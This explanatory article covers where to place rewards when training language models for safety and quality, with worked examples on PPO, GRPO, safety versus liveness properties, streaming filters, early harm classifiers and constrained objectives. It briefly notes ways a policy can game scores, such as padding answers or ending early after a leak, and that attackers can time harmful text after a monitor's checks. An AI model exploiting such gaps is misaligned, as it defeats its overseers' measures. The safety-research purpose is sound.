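# Per-token and end-of-sequence rewards for safety and quality in text generation

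## How a language model is trained on rewards

A large language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Reinforcement learning improves the model by scoring the text it writes and adjusting its weights to make text with a high score, or *reward*, more likely. A developer may give a single reward at the last token (a *terminal* reward) or many rewards along the way (*dense* rewards, one per token, sentence or step). The choice matters most when the developer wants several things at once. For example, a customer-service assistant must not disclose private data at any point in its answer, but nobody can tell whether it has solved the customer's problem until the answer is complete.

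Reinforcement learning comes late in training. Developers first train the network to predict the next token over a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that became standard around the release of ChatGPT, people next compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. A second network, the *reward model*, learns from these comparisons to score the quality of any response. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), early versions of this process used about 10,000 example answers, 100,000 prompts with compared responses, and another 100,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. A newer variant replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer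 is correct.

### Writing as a sequence of decisions

In reinforcement learning, an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) describes text generation in these terms. The state is the *prefix*, which is the prompt $x$ plus everything generated so far, $s_t = (x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$. The action $a_t$ is the next token, $y_t$. The *policy* $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the language model with weights $\theta$, which gives each possible next token a probability. The new state is the old prefix plus the new token, so there is no uncertain environment to model, as there would be for a robot. The episode ends at step $T$, when the policy produces a special *end-of-sequence* (EOS) token.

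Some responses never reach the end-of-sequence (EOS) token because developers cap the length to save computing time. Lambert warns that these truncated responses are unlike anything in the reward model's training data and get unpredictable scores. He suggests running the reward model only on responses that reach EOS and penalising the others.

One can also treat the whole response as a single action with a single reward, which is called a *bandit* problem. Unlike the bandit description, the token-level description allows a reward partway through the response, but its unit is somewhat arbitrary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the string "2024" may take one to four tokens depending on the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), and that the real decision usually falls on the first token of a word, which nearly determines the rest.

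In this example, a support assistant answers a customer in five sentences. The third sentence discloses another customer's phone number, so the answer receives a safety score of −1. The fifth completes a full solution to the customer's problem, so the answer also receives a quality score of +1. It receives no other scores. Each sentence counts as one step so that the arithmetic can be done by hand.

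### Rewards, returns and advantages

Write $r_t$ for the reward that arrives at step $t$. If each score arrives with the sentence that earned it, the rewards in the example are 0, 0, −1, 0, +1. The *return* is their total over the episode,

$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1} r_t ,$$

where the *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. With $\gamma = 1$ the return is 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it is −0.81 + 0.66, or about −0.15, so that the leak outweighs the solution merely because it came two sentences sooner. Discounting keeps the total finite in tasks that never end, and it balances near rewards against distant ones. Lambert reports that virtually all RLHF implementations set $\gamma = 1$, since the score concerns the response as a whole and nothing justifies weighting tokens by position. He adds that discounting may become relevant again for agents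 that take real steps in sequence, such as running code or browsing the web.

A token cannot influence rewards that came before it. The relevant figure for judging the token at step $t$ is therefore the *reward-to-go*,

$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t} r_k ,$$

which in the example, with $\gamma = 1$, runs 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 from the first sentence to the fifth. The simplest training rule, the *policy gradient*, uses this number directly:

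$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

The gradient term gives the direction to change the weights to make the chosen token more likely. $G_t$ scales the change, and a negative $G_t$ reverses its direction. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over responses the policy might generate, and in practice the developer estimates it from a modest number of samples.

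Those estimates are noisy. The same prompt can yield a good response on one draw and a poor one on the next, and the noise is worse when most rewards are zero. The usual cure is to subtract a *baseline* $b(s_t)$, an expected score that depends on the prefix but not on the token chosen. If every answer to an easy question earns 1, the plain rule pushes up the probability of every one of them; subtract a baseline of 1 and the pointless push disappears. The subtraction leaves the average update unchanged, because

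$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0 .$$

A natural baseline is the average reward-to-go from the prefix in question, the *value* $V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t]$. Let $Q(s_t, a_t)$ be the same average once the next token is also fixed. The *advantage* of a token is the difference between the two, that is, how much better or worse the token turned out than was to be expected at that point:

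$$A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t).$$

In text generation, the current prefix and the chosen token determine the next prefix, so $Q(s_t, a_t)$ equals the reward $r_t$ plus the discounted value of the new prefix, $\gamma V(s_{t+1})$, where $V$ is zero after the last token. The true $V$ is unknown, so a learned model called a *critic* predicts it from the prefix. This is one way to do *credit assignment*, which means working out which tokens caused a good or bad result.

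### From rewards to updates: PPO and GRPO

Two algorithms dominate the literature on language models. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, devised for simulated robots and video games, trains a critic alongside the policy. At each token it computes the critic's surprise, $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, and then combines the surprises from that token onward into *generalised advantage estimation* (GAE):

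$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l \, \delta_{t+l}.$$

The setting $\lambda$ controls how much the advantage estimate relies on the critic. At $\lambda = 0$ the estimate uses only the immediate surprise, so it is steady but inherits the critic's errors. At $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$ the sum reduces to $G_t - V(s_t)$, the observed reward-to-go minus the prediction, which is noisy but free of that bias. Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default. He also illustrates the critic with a response that receives a single score, 0.73, at the end. The critic's predictions rise from 0.45 early in the response to 0.73 at the last token, so the advantage, taken here as the score minus the prediction, falls from 0.28 to zero as the outcome becomes clear. The critic learns by reducing the squared error between its predictions and the returns.

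PPO also limits how far one batch of responses can move the policy. With $\rho_t$ for the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the batch, the algorithm maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big).$$

Once a good token has become more than $1+\epsilon$ times as likely as before, making it still more likely doesn't raise the objective any further. The same is true of making a bad token less likely once it has fallen below $1-\epsilon$ times its earlier probability. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 without any such limit. That difference may overstate the benefit of clipping for language models, because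 developers often take a single update step per batch, as Lambert notes, and then $\rho_t$ is still 1 and clipping has no effect.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does away with the critic. Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced it as a variant of PPO that needs less memory, and the saving is large because, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), a critic is typically as big as the policy. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, each response $i$ receives a total reward $R_i$, and the advantage is the response's standing within its group:

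$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Every token of response $i$ then gets the same $A_i$, and the update uses PPO's clipping. If four of eight answers to a maths problem are correct (reward 1) and four are wrong (reward 0), the correct ones get +1 and the others −1. If only one is correct, it gets about +2.65 and the other seven about −0.38 each. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Among questions with mixed results, dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to those on which nearly all answers succeed or nearly all fail. Lambert describes a proposal to drop the division for that reason, and its drawback, a weaker signal from hard problems that the model rarely solves.

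*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) adds that a critic is hard to train when only the last token carries a reward, which is another reason to leave it out. The drawback of a uniform advantage is that, in the support assistant's answer, the sentence with the phone number and the sentence with the solution would become more or less likely together. GRPO can do better when intermediate steps are scored, because each token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised rewards of the steps that follow.

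### The usual layout of rewards

In RLHF, the reward model scores finished responses. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes a reward model made by replacing a language model's last layer, which predicts the next token, with a layer that outputs a single number. Developers use the output at the final token as the response's score. That score becomes the reward at the end-of-sequence (EOS) token, and every earlier token gets a reward of zero.

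Alongside it runs a second reward that does arrive at every token. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, the *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and penalise the policy for drifting away from it. The measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they part. *Safe RLHF* (2023) gives the combined reward in a form equivalent to

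$$r_t = \underbrace{-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}}_{\text{every token}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{1}[t = T]\; R_{\text{RM}}(x, y)}_{\text{last token only}} ,$$

where $R_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score, $\mathbb{1}[t=T]$ equals 1 at the last token and 0 elsewhere, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the policy writes a token to which it gives probability 0.6 where the reference model gives 0.3. The token costs $0.1 \times \log 2$, about 0.07. A token that the policy finds less likely than the reference model does brings a small bonus instead. Averaged over the policy's own choices, though, the term can never be positive, because a KL divergence is never negative.

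The penalty exists because the reward model only approximates human judgement. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), added it at each token to curb over-optimisation, in which the policy's score rises but its responses don't improve. According to *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, the penalty also keeps responses close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most reliable.

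Common practice already combines a per-token reward with an end-of-sequence reward. The per-token reward is only the drift term, which carries no information about whether a sentence is helpful or harmful. As *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) observes, the model gets no other feedback about intermediate tokens. *From r to Q* (2024) finds a contradiction here, because developers learn the reward as if the whole response were one action and then optimise token by token. This is more a gap than a contradiction, and the critic has to fill it by estimating how each prefix affects the final score.

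The drift penalty divides exactly among tokens. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log ratio for the whole response is the sum of the per-token log ratios. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that rare words receive a larger total penalty because tokenizers split them into more pieces. That worry seems overstated where the later pieces of a word are nearly certain under both models, since each then adds almost nothing to the penalty.

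Developers also differ in where they apply the penalty. PPO implementations usually subtract it from the reward at each token. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out is a simpler, critic-free method that compares each response with the average of the others in its group. It adds up the drift over the response and includes the total in the final score, which turns a per-token reward into a terminal one. GRPO normally leaves the rewards unchanged and adds the penalty to the training loss. According to Lambert, many developers of reasoning models now omit the penalty. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains a model to use tools in mathematics, also omits it and takes its reward from a rule-based check of the result. In a set-up like that, a single number at the end would have to reflect both the support assistant's leak and its solution, and the position of the −1 affects what the model can learn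 from it.

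## Deciding when each objective can be judged

In the support assistant's answer, the −1 belongs at the third sentence because nothing in the fourth or fifth can take the phone number back. The +1 has to wait for the fifth, where the solution becomes complete. A developer with a longer list of objectives can sort them the same way, by asking of each one:

1. Can a prefix already settle it, whatever comes next?
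2. Can later text undo it?
3. Does it sit in one place, or spread over the whole response?

An *invariant objective* is a requirement that must hold at every point of the response, such as not disclosing private data. A single sentence can violate it, and nothing later in the response can undo the violation. A *terminal objective*, such as solving the customer's problem, can't be judged until the response ends. Many objectives fall between these two, and for them it is easiest to put the reward at the wrong point in the response.

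### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists have made nearly the same distinction for programs since the 1970s. Testing cannot establish that several processes running at once behave correctly, because they can interleave in too many ways. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) divided what must be proved instead into *safety properties*, which require that something will not happen, and *liveness properties*, which require that something will happen.

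In Lamport's main example, one process puts messages into a buffer that holds up to $b$ of them, and another takes them out. The first must not write to a full buffer and the second must not read from an empty one, so the number of messages $n$ must satisfy $0 \le n \le b$ at every step. He calls such a condition *invariant* and proves it by checking that it holds at the start and that no step can break it. Eventual termination is a liveness property, which needs a different kind of proof.

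Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. Let $\sigma$ be an infinite run of a program and $\sigma_i$ its first $i$ states. Let $\alpha$ stand for any finite beginning and $\beta$ for any infinite continuation. A property $P$ is a safety property if

$$\sigma \not\models P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\ \forall \beta:\ \sigma_i\beta \not\models P ,$$

that is, if every run that breaks $P$ reaches an identifiable point after which no continuation can save it. $P$ is a liveness property if

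$$\forall \alpha\ \exists \beta:\ \alpha\beta \models P ,$$

so that no beginning, however unpromising, is beyond hope. The support assistant's first three sentences break "disclose no private data" in just this irreparable way, while "solve the problem" is still within reach.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For a requirement $P$, the safety part is the smallest safety property $\bar P$ that contains it. The runs in $\bar P$ but outside $P$ violate the requirement even though, at every step, they could still have been continued in a way that satisfied it. Forbidding exactly those runs gives a liveness property $L$, and $P = \bar P \cap L$. For example, "solve the problem, and disclose nothing before you do" splits into "no disclosure before the solution" and "the solution arrives eventually". The theorem helps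 a designer less than it seems to, because it doesn't guarantee that the split is the natural one. Alpern and Schneider also show that any property is the intersection of two liveness properties, provided the program has more than one possible state.

Prohibitions combine more easily than goals because two safety properties together always make another safety property. A developer can therefore add "no slurs" to "no private data" and check each separately. Two liveness properties together don't always make another liveness property. For example, "from some point on, write only French" and "from some point on, write only German" can each still be achieved after any beginning, but no text can satisfy both.

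*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) follows Kupferman and Vardi in calling a prefix *bad* if every continuation violates the property and *good* if every continuation satisfies it. A liveness property has no bad prefixes, as *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010) points out. A program that watches the run can therefore at most confirm success, and for most liveness properties it cannot do even that. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) also describes *ugly prefixes*, after which no finite amount of further output can settle the verdict. Most prefixes of an ordinary answer are none of these, because the verdict is still open but will be reached later.

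### Why the fit with finite text is loose

This theory concerns runs that can go on forever, and Alpern and Schneider treat a program that stops as one that repeats its final state endlessly. In text generation, nothing can follow the EOS token, so a finished response that fails any requirement has a bad prefix, even if that prefix is the whole response including EOS. Alpern and Schneider accordingly count "never stop with a wrong result" as a safety property, and "never end the answer with the problem unsolved" is one for the same reason. The only liveness requirement left is that the model eventually stops. A length cap makes this a safety property too, because a response that has not ended by token 4,000 has definitely failed "reach the EOS token within 4,000 tokens". *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) warns that the definition of safety becomes subtle when finite runs are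 allowed alongside infinite ones.

For capped text, every requirement is formally a safety property, so the classification doesn't distinguish between them. A designer can still use how far before the end of the response each objective is decided. A leak in the third of five sentences can be judged with two sentences left, but a missing solution can't be confirmed until the last token.

The word "safety" can also mislead. In Lamport's sense it has no connection with harm, so even a wrong sum breaks a safety property. The rule "if the user mentions suicide, give a helpline number somewhere in the answer" does protect people from harm, but it cannot fail before the answer ends.

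*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) applies the distinction to finite records of an AI agent's actions. Its system checks the agent's tool calls, such as searches and file reads, against written rules. Before each call, it adds the proposed call to the record so far and can block the call if it would definitively break a rule. The rule "search before you answer" can be broken as soon as the agent answers, but the system waits until the run ends to judge "a citation must eventually follow every search", because the citation may still come.

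### The questions applied to seven objectives

The answers below follow from the definitions, not from measurement, and a small change in the wording of an objective can change them.

| Objective | Can a prefix settle it? | Can later text undo it? | Where is the fault? | When to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leaked password | Yes, once enough of the password is out | No | One place | As it appears |
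| No slur used as an insult | Usually, though the sentence may turn out to be a quotation | Rarely, once the sentence is complete | One word and its context | End of the sentence |
| No harmful instructions assembled from harmless sentences | Yes, when the last necessary piece arrives | No | Spread over several sentences | Repeatedly, on the whole prefix |
| No false claim left standing, where the text may quote a claim and then refute it | No | Yes, by refuting it | The claim in one place, the refutation in another | End of the passage or response |
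| No contradiction | Yes, at the second of two conflicting statements | Only if the objective allows corrections | Two places | At the second statement, and again at the end if corrections count |
| Coherence | Seldom | Often | The whole response | End |
| Task completion | Success sometimes, failure only at the end | Yes, a later mistake can spoil a solution | Usually the whole response | End |

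Whether a later correction can fix a contradiction depends on how the objective is worded. If the objective is that no two statements conflict, it fails permanently as soon as the second statement contradicts the first. If the reader only has to know which statement holds, adding "I was wrong above, the fee is £20" is enough to meet it. Models that reason at length often correct themselves, and the stricter wording would penalize this useful behavior.

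Task completion is also hard to judge from a prefix. A prefix that contains a working solution looks good, but the model can still add a step that breaks it. In customer service, it may be impossible to judge even the complete text until the customer has tried the advice.

### Where "safety per token, quality at the end" fails

Rewarding every safety objective at each token and every quality objective at the end of the sequence goes wrong for several of the objectives. It works for the password and for task completion, which are probably the cases that suggest this rule.

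Harm can accumulate across a text, so an objective can fail at a definite moment without any single sentence being responsible. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) describes a text filter that shows this in its simplest form. Each rule names two patterns, and text breaks the rule only when both have appeared. In the paper's worked example, the patterns are the words "color" and "shape", either of which is allowed alone. The filter lets "color" through and later withholds the piece of text containing "shape". A scorer that read each piece separately would have found nothing wrong with any of them. A penalty on "shape" marks the moment the violation became complete, but "color" contributed just as much to it. The same holds for instructions in which the fourth harmless step completes a dangerous procedure.

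Other apparent violations disappear when more text arrives. Frost's patterns match whole words, so a search for "cat" matches a text that ends with "cat" but stops matching if the next letter is an "s". Similarly, a quoted false claim may be refuted in the sentences that follow. If the claim is penalized as soon as it appears, the model learns to avoid quoting claims it is about to refute.

Acting too soon on a fault that can still be repaired can do measurable harm. Elkoussy and Perez tried two ways of enforcing their rules on seven models. In the milder one, the system blocked a call that broke a rule and warned the agent, but let the call through if the agent insisted. Compliance rose on five of the seven models. The harsher one ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule, and on four models it did worse than both the milder version and no enforcement. They attribute this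 to the agent having no chance to recover once the run ends. Training differs from enforcement, but a designer makes a similar mistake by scoring an objective as settled when it is still undecided.

Some safety objectives concern omissions, such as a missing helpline number. An omission has no location in the text, and a scorer that penalised the number's absence at every token would penalise every opening sentence that didn't contain it, even if the number appeared later.

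Some quality faults have an exact location, which a single score at the end would hide. For example, a calculation may go wrong on a particular line, or a program may call a nonexistent function at a particular character. Elkoussy and Perez test whether each tool call has exactly the right arguments, including values that the agent had to compute from earlier results. One early arithmetic error makes many later checks fail, so they give these checks less weight to keep the error from bringing the whole score close to zero. A later line can also correct an earlier error, so the developer has to decide whether the objective requires every line to be correct or only the final answer.

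The label "safety" or "quality" is therefore a poor guide to when an objective can be judged, and a developer does better to use the answers to the three questions.

### Text the reader has already seen

Whether later text can undo a fault depends partly on when the user sees the answer. Most assistants *stream* their answers, showing text to the user while the model is still writing. A system that holds back the whole answer until it is complete can delete a leaked number before anyone reads it, but a system that streams has already shown the number to the user. Streaming also makes it harder to correct a false claim by refuting it two paragraphs later, since some readers will stop before the refutation and others may believe the claim until they reach it.

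Frost builds his filter around this point, because a check cannot recall text that has already been released. The system passes each new piece of text to the filter and releases it only if the text so far breaks no rule. The filter therefore has to decide without seeing what comes next. In the worked example, it withholds "shape" even though an "s" might have followed and cancelled the match. This seems right for a displayed answer, where delaying a harmless word does much less damage than showing a harmful one.

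Judging every prefix takes time, however. If the filter rereads the whole answer whenever a piece arrives, the total work grows with the square of the length. On a text of 16,384 characters split into pieces of 64, Frost measured a median of 96.6 milliseconds for rereading and 30.2 for a filter that resumed where it had stopped. With pieces of 512 characters, rereading was faster, at 12.4 milliseconds against 29.4. The two methods must reach the same decisions, and Frost found no disagreement in 101,653 test cases that split the text in different ways. This is evidence that the resuming filter follows its written rules but, as Frost says, not that the rules catch harm.

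The developer should consider which problems later text can still fix after the system has released the earlier text. If the system releases whole sentences, a slur causes no trouble when the rest of the sentence shows that it is part of a quotation. If it releases one token at a time, the reader sees the slur before the context.

### How much the beginning reveals

A classifier may be able to predict a verdict well before the text determines it. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) measured how early this is possible in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*. They gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, which produced 41,944 usable pairs of prompt and response. The language model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite labelled each pair by whether the response complied with a malicious request. In a sample of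 1,050 pairs, the model and two human annotators all agreed on the label for 90% of them. Only 3.66% of the 41,944 pairs were harmful.

The shortest possible prefix is the prompt alone, which gives little basis for judging whether a response will be safe. About half the prompts were labeled malicious in their source datasets, yet at least 93% of the responses to those prompts were safe. Of the 509 prompts that led at least one model to give a harmful response, only 18 led all seven to do so.

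Mishra and colleagues then trained five classifiers on complete responses and tested them on the first 10%, 20% and so on of each response. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 when a classifier ranks every harmful response above every safe one. Random ranking would score about 0.036 here, the share of harmful pairs. The best classifier, based on Llama Guard 3, scored 0.052 from the prompt alone, about 0.78 from the first 30% of the response and 0.885 from all of it. The other four scored 0.38 to 0.51 from the prompt alone and 0.65 to 0.71 from the full response. With the first 30% of a response, the five classifiers reached roughly 85–95% of their full-response scores.

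Harm in these results means compliance with a malicious request, which a model tends to show in its opening words ("Sure! Here is how…"). The support assistant's leak has no such early sign, because it comes in the middle of a helpful answer to an honest question. An early alarm also doesn't mean the text so far is a bad prefix in the logical sense, since the model could still change course. Even with the complete response, the best classifier missed about an eighth of the harmful responses, and about a quarter of its alarms were false. Mishra and colleagues tested fixed prefixes and never ran a monitor that stops a response, so they can't say how much harmful text would reach a reader first. They also point out that an attacker who knew when the checks took place could make the harmful part come after them.

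*PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues at Alibaba, 2026) reports even earlier detection. Its classifier reads the internal activations of the model it protects and can give a risk score at every token. Of the unsafe responses it detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first 10% of the tokens and 92.3% within the first 20%. These percentages exclude the responses it missed, and the test records when the score first crossed the threshold without checking whether anything harmful had yet appeared. The activations also carry information about the user's question, so some of the early flags may be reactions to the question.

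Lin and colleagues also observe that risk usually shows across phrases or passages and seldom in single tokens, so they let the system report a score only every few tokens, ten in their classification tests. They did not test this observation directly, but they compared versions of PGuard with and without a running memory of earlier tokens. On text responses with the Qwen3.5-9B model, the version without memory reached an average $F_1$ (a combination of precision and recall, at best 1) of 0.795, and the two with memory reached 0.833 and 0.860. With the same model, however, the version without memory did best on questions about cyberattacks and weapons.

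The comparison only partly supports the observation, because the activations at a single token already summarise much of the preceding text. A second test, which measured how often the score stayed above 0.5 for at least 50 tokens after crossing it, has a similar weakness. The score did so in about 93% of flagged cases for one of the designs with memory and in 60–69% for the design without, but that memory is a moving average, which changes slowly by construction.

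Still, the observation agrees with the table, in which only the password and perhaps the slur involve just a few tokens. With a score every ten tokens, each token is checked within nine steps. That delay is short for instructions that take three paragraphs to become dangerous, but a full password can appear on the screen before the next check.

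## Combining scores from different moments

A developer who scores a response at several moments still has to combine the scores into a single number for training to increase, and the method of combining them affects which responses the model learns to write. For example, each sentence in two five-sentence answers might get a safety score from 0 (clean) to −1 (a serious violation). Response A scores 0, 0, −1, 0, 0, like the support assistant's answer with the phone number. Response B scores −0.3 on every sentence, perhaps because it is mildly insulting throughout.

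| Rule | A | B | A plus fifteen clean sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −1 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Mean | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.05 |
| Sum with a discount of 0.9 per sentence | −0.81 | −1.23 | −0.81 |
| Minimum | −1 | −0.3 | −1 |

A scores higher under the sum and the mean, but B scores higher under the minimum. Adding the scores assumes that enough small harms equal a large one, which is plausible for insults. Taking the minimum assumes that a response is as bad as its worst moment, which is plausible for a leaked password because four harmless sentences don't undo the leak.

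The mean is hard to defend for either kind of harm. Adding fifteen clean sentences to A shrinks its penalty from −0.2 to −0.05 although the phone number is still there, so a model can raise its score by padding. Padding leaves the sum unchanged only if clean sentences score zero. If each earned +0.1, the extra fifteen would add 1.5 and outweigh the leak's −1. Padding cannot raise the minimum, but one leak and five leaks both give −1, so further violations after the first add no penalty.

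The sum also depends on what the classifier reads. If it rereads the whole prefix after every sentence, it flags the leak each time, and A scores 0, 0, −1, −1, −1. The sum is then −3, while the minimum is still −1. The same leak would lower the sum by 5 in the first sentence and by 1 in the last, so a model that has just leaked something can limit the penalty by ending the answer at once. A developer who wants a sum should therefore add up only the changes in the score from one prefix to the next.

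Discounting shrinks the penalty that earlier tokens receive, depending on their distance from the violation. With a discount factor of 0.99 per token, the first token receives less than 1% of a penalty given at token 500 ($0.99^{499} \approx 0.0066$). The token that completed the violation still gets the full penalty, but the opening that led to it, such as a first sentence promising the user a forbidden recipe, gets almost none.

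Long responses also give rare events more chances to occur. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a violation, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 tokens is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{1000} \approx 9.5\%.$$

Keeping the share of bad responses below 1% requires a violation rate of about 1 in 100,000 per token. This calculation assumes that tokens are independent, but violations cluster on certain prompts, so the overall share of bad responses may be lower than 9.5% and the share on dangerous prompts much higher. Either way, a model with a very low average violation rate per token can still produce too many bad responses.

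### Limits on the average cost

Instead of merging quality and safety into one total, a developer can keep two. In a *constrained Markov decision process*, the policy earns rewards $r_t$ and incurs non-negative safety costs $c_t$, and the aim is to

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d .$$

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, write this problem for text generation. Their task score arrives only with the EOS token, while the safety cost can be above zero for any partial answer, so that a system can flag harm before the end. The developer no longer has to say how many points of quality a leak is worth, and sets the limit $d$ instead. (Training usually enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable price on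 violations.)

The limit applies to an average, and very different policies can have the same average. If $d = 0.01$, a model meets the limit if it is slightly rude in every response, at a cost of 0.01 each time, or if it publishes a customer database in one response out of 10,000, at a cost of 100, and is faultless in the rest. The average also runs over prompts, so a model that always leaks on one prompt in a hundred and never on the others passes if each leak has a cost of 1. In their survey of safe control, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) call the lack of guarantees of persistent safety the framework's main drawback. They add that choosing the limit takes tuning or prior familiarity with the environment.

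An average limit is still reasonable for mild, frequent harms, such as needless refusals or a curt tone. But the developer usually wants the constraint to hold in every response when the harm is an irreversible disclosure.

### Limits on every response

A constraint holds *almost surely* if the probability of breaking it is zero. Ji and colleagues get there by adding one number to the state, the safety budget that remains. It starts at $z_0 = d$, and after each token it becomes

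$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma} .$$

With $\gamma = 1$, a budget of 0.5 and costs of 0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.2, the remaining budget $z_t$ is 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 and then −0.1. Because costs are never negative, a budget that has been exceeded cannot recover. The task cost, which the model tries to minimise, is unchanged while $z_t$ is above zero and becomes infinite once $z_t$ is zero or less. The objective now includes the constraint, so ordinary methods apply. A policy that exceeds the budget with positive probability has an infinite expected task cost, so any policy with a finite expected task cost stays within budget almost surely.

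The budget must start above zero, since the rule treats $z_t = 0$ as exhausted. If a violation has a cost of 1 and $\gamma = 1$, any budget between 0 and 1 forbids violations. With $\gamma = 0.99$, though, a violation at token 500 subtracts less than 0.01 from the budget, so a constraint that nominally covers every response would allow it. The remaining budget can in principle be computed from the prefix, which contains everything the model has written, but supplying it means the critic doesn't have to recompute it at each token.

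A language model gives almost every token a probability above zero, so sampling from it directly can rarely satisfy a constraint with probability one, however long the training. Continuations that would violate the constraint have to be excluded during generation. Ji and colleagues' system, InferenceGuard, therefore leaves the model's weights unchanged. It generates several candidate continuations and chooses among them using safety costs and a small critic that takes the model's internal state and the remaining budget as input.

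With InferenceGuard, 91.04% of responses from Alpaca-7B were safe, as were 100% of those from Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training. The theorem concerns an optimal policy and the costs assigned by the cost model. A search over a limited number of candidates with a learned critic satisfies neither condition exactly, which may explain why about 9% of Alpaca-7B's responses were still unsafe.

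### The worst-step objective

A developer who cares only about the worst moment can optimise the minimum directly. The mathematics comes from *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, a branch of control theory that works out from which positions a vehicle can still avoid a collision or reach a goal. Let $q(s)$ be the safety score of the step that has just ended at prefix $s$. The *worst-step value* is the lowest score from here on, if the model continues as well as it can:

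$$V(s_t) = \max_{\text{continuations}}\ \min_{k \ge t}\ q(s_k).$$

The lowest of all the remaining scores is the smaller of two numbers, the current score and the lowest of the later ones. The model can no longer change the current score, so its choice affects only the later ones. With $s'$ for the prefix after token $a$, this gives

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{ q(s),\ \max_a V(s') \Big\},$$

and $V(s) = q(s)$ at the EOS token. A relation of this kind between the value of one state and the value of the next is a *Bellman equation*. The usual one adds the reward to the next value, and here a minimum takes the place of the addition. For response A as written, the lowest remaining score runs −1, −1, −1, 0, 0, so the sentences after the leak start with a clean record. For B it is −0.3 throughout.

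Reinforcement learning often solves a Bellman equation by starting from a guess and repeatedly applying the equation's right-hand side. This works from any starting guess if the update is a *contraction*, meaning that it always shrinks the distance between two guesses by at least a fixed proportion. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) shows that the worst-step update is not a contraction. If no score is below −1 and the guess is −5 everywhere, the update returns −5 everywhere, so repeating it never corrects the error.

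The failure applies to tasks that go on indefinitely. When text has a length cap, the value at the last token is known, and a developer can work backwards from it to calculate the value of every earlier prefix. The worst-step equation can therefore be used without discounting, just as most RLHF systems already sum rewards without discounting.

For endless tasks, control researchers restore the contraction with a discount. Ganai and colleagues compare two forms, which for scores of zero or less come to

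$$V(s) = \min\Big\{ q(s),\ \gamma \max_a V(s') \Big\}$$

and

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,q(s) + \gamma \min\Big\{ q(s),\ \max_a V(s') \Big\}.$$

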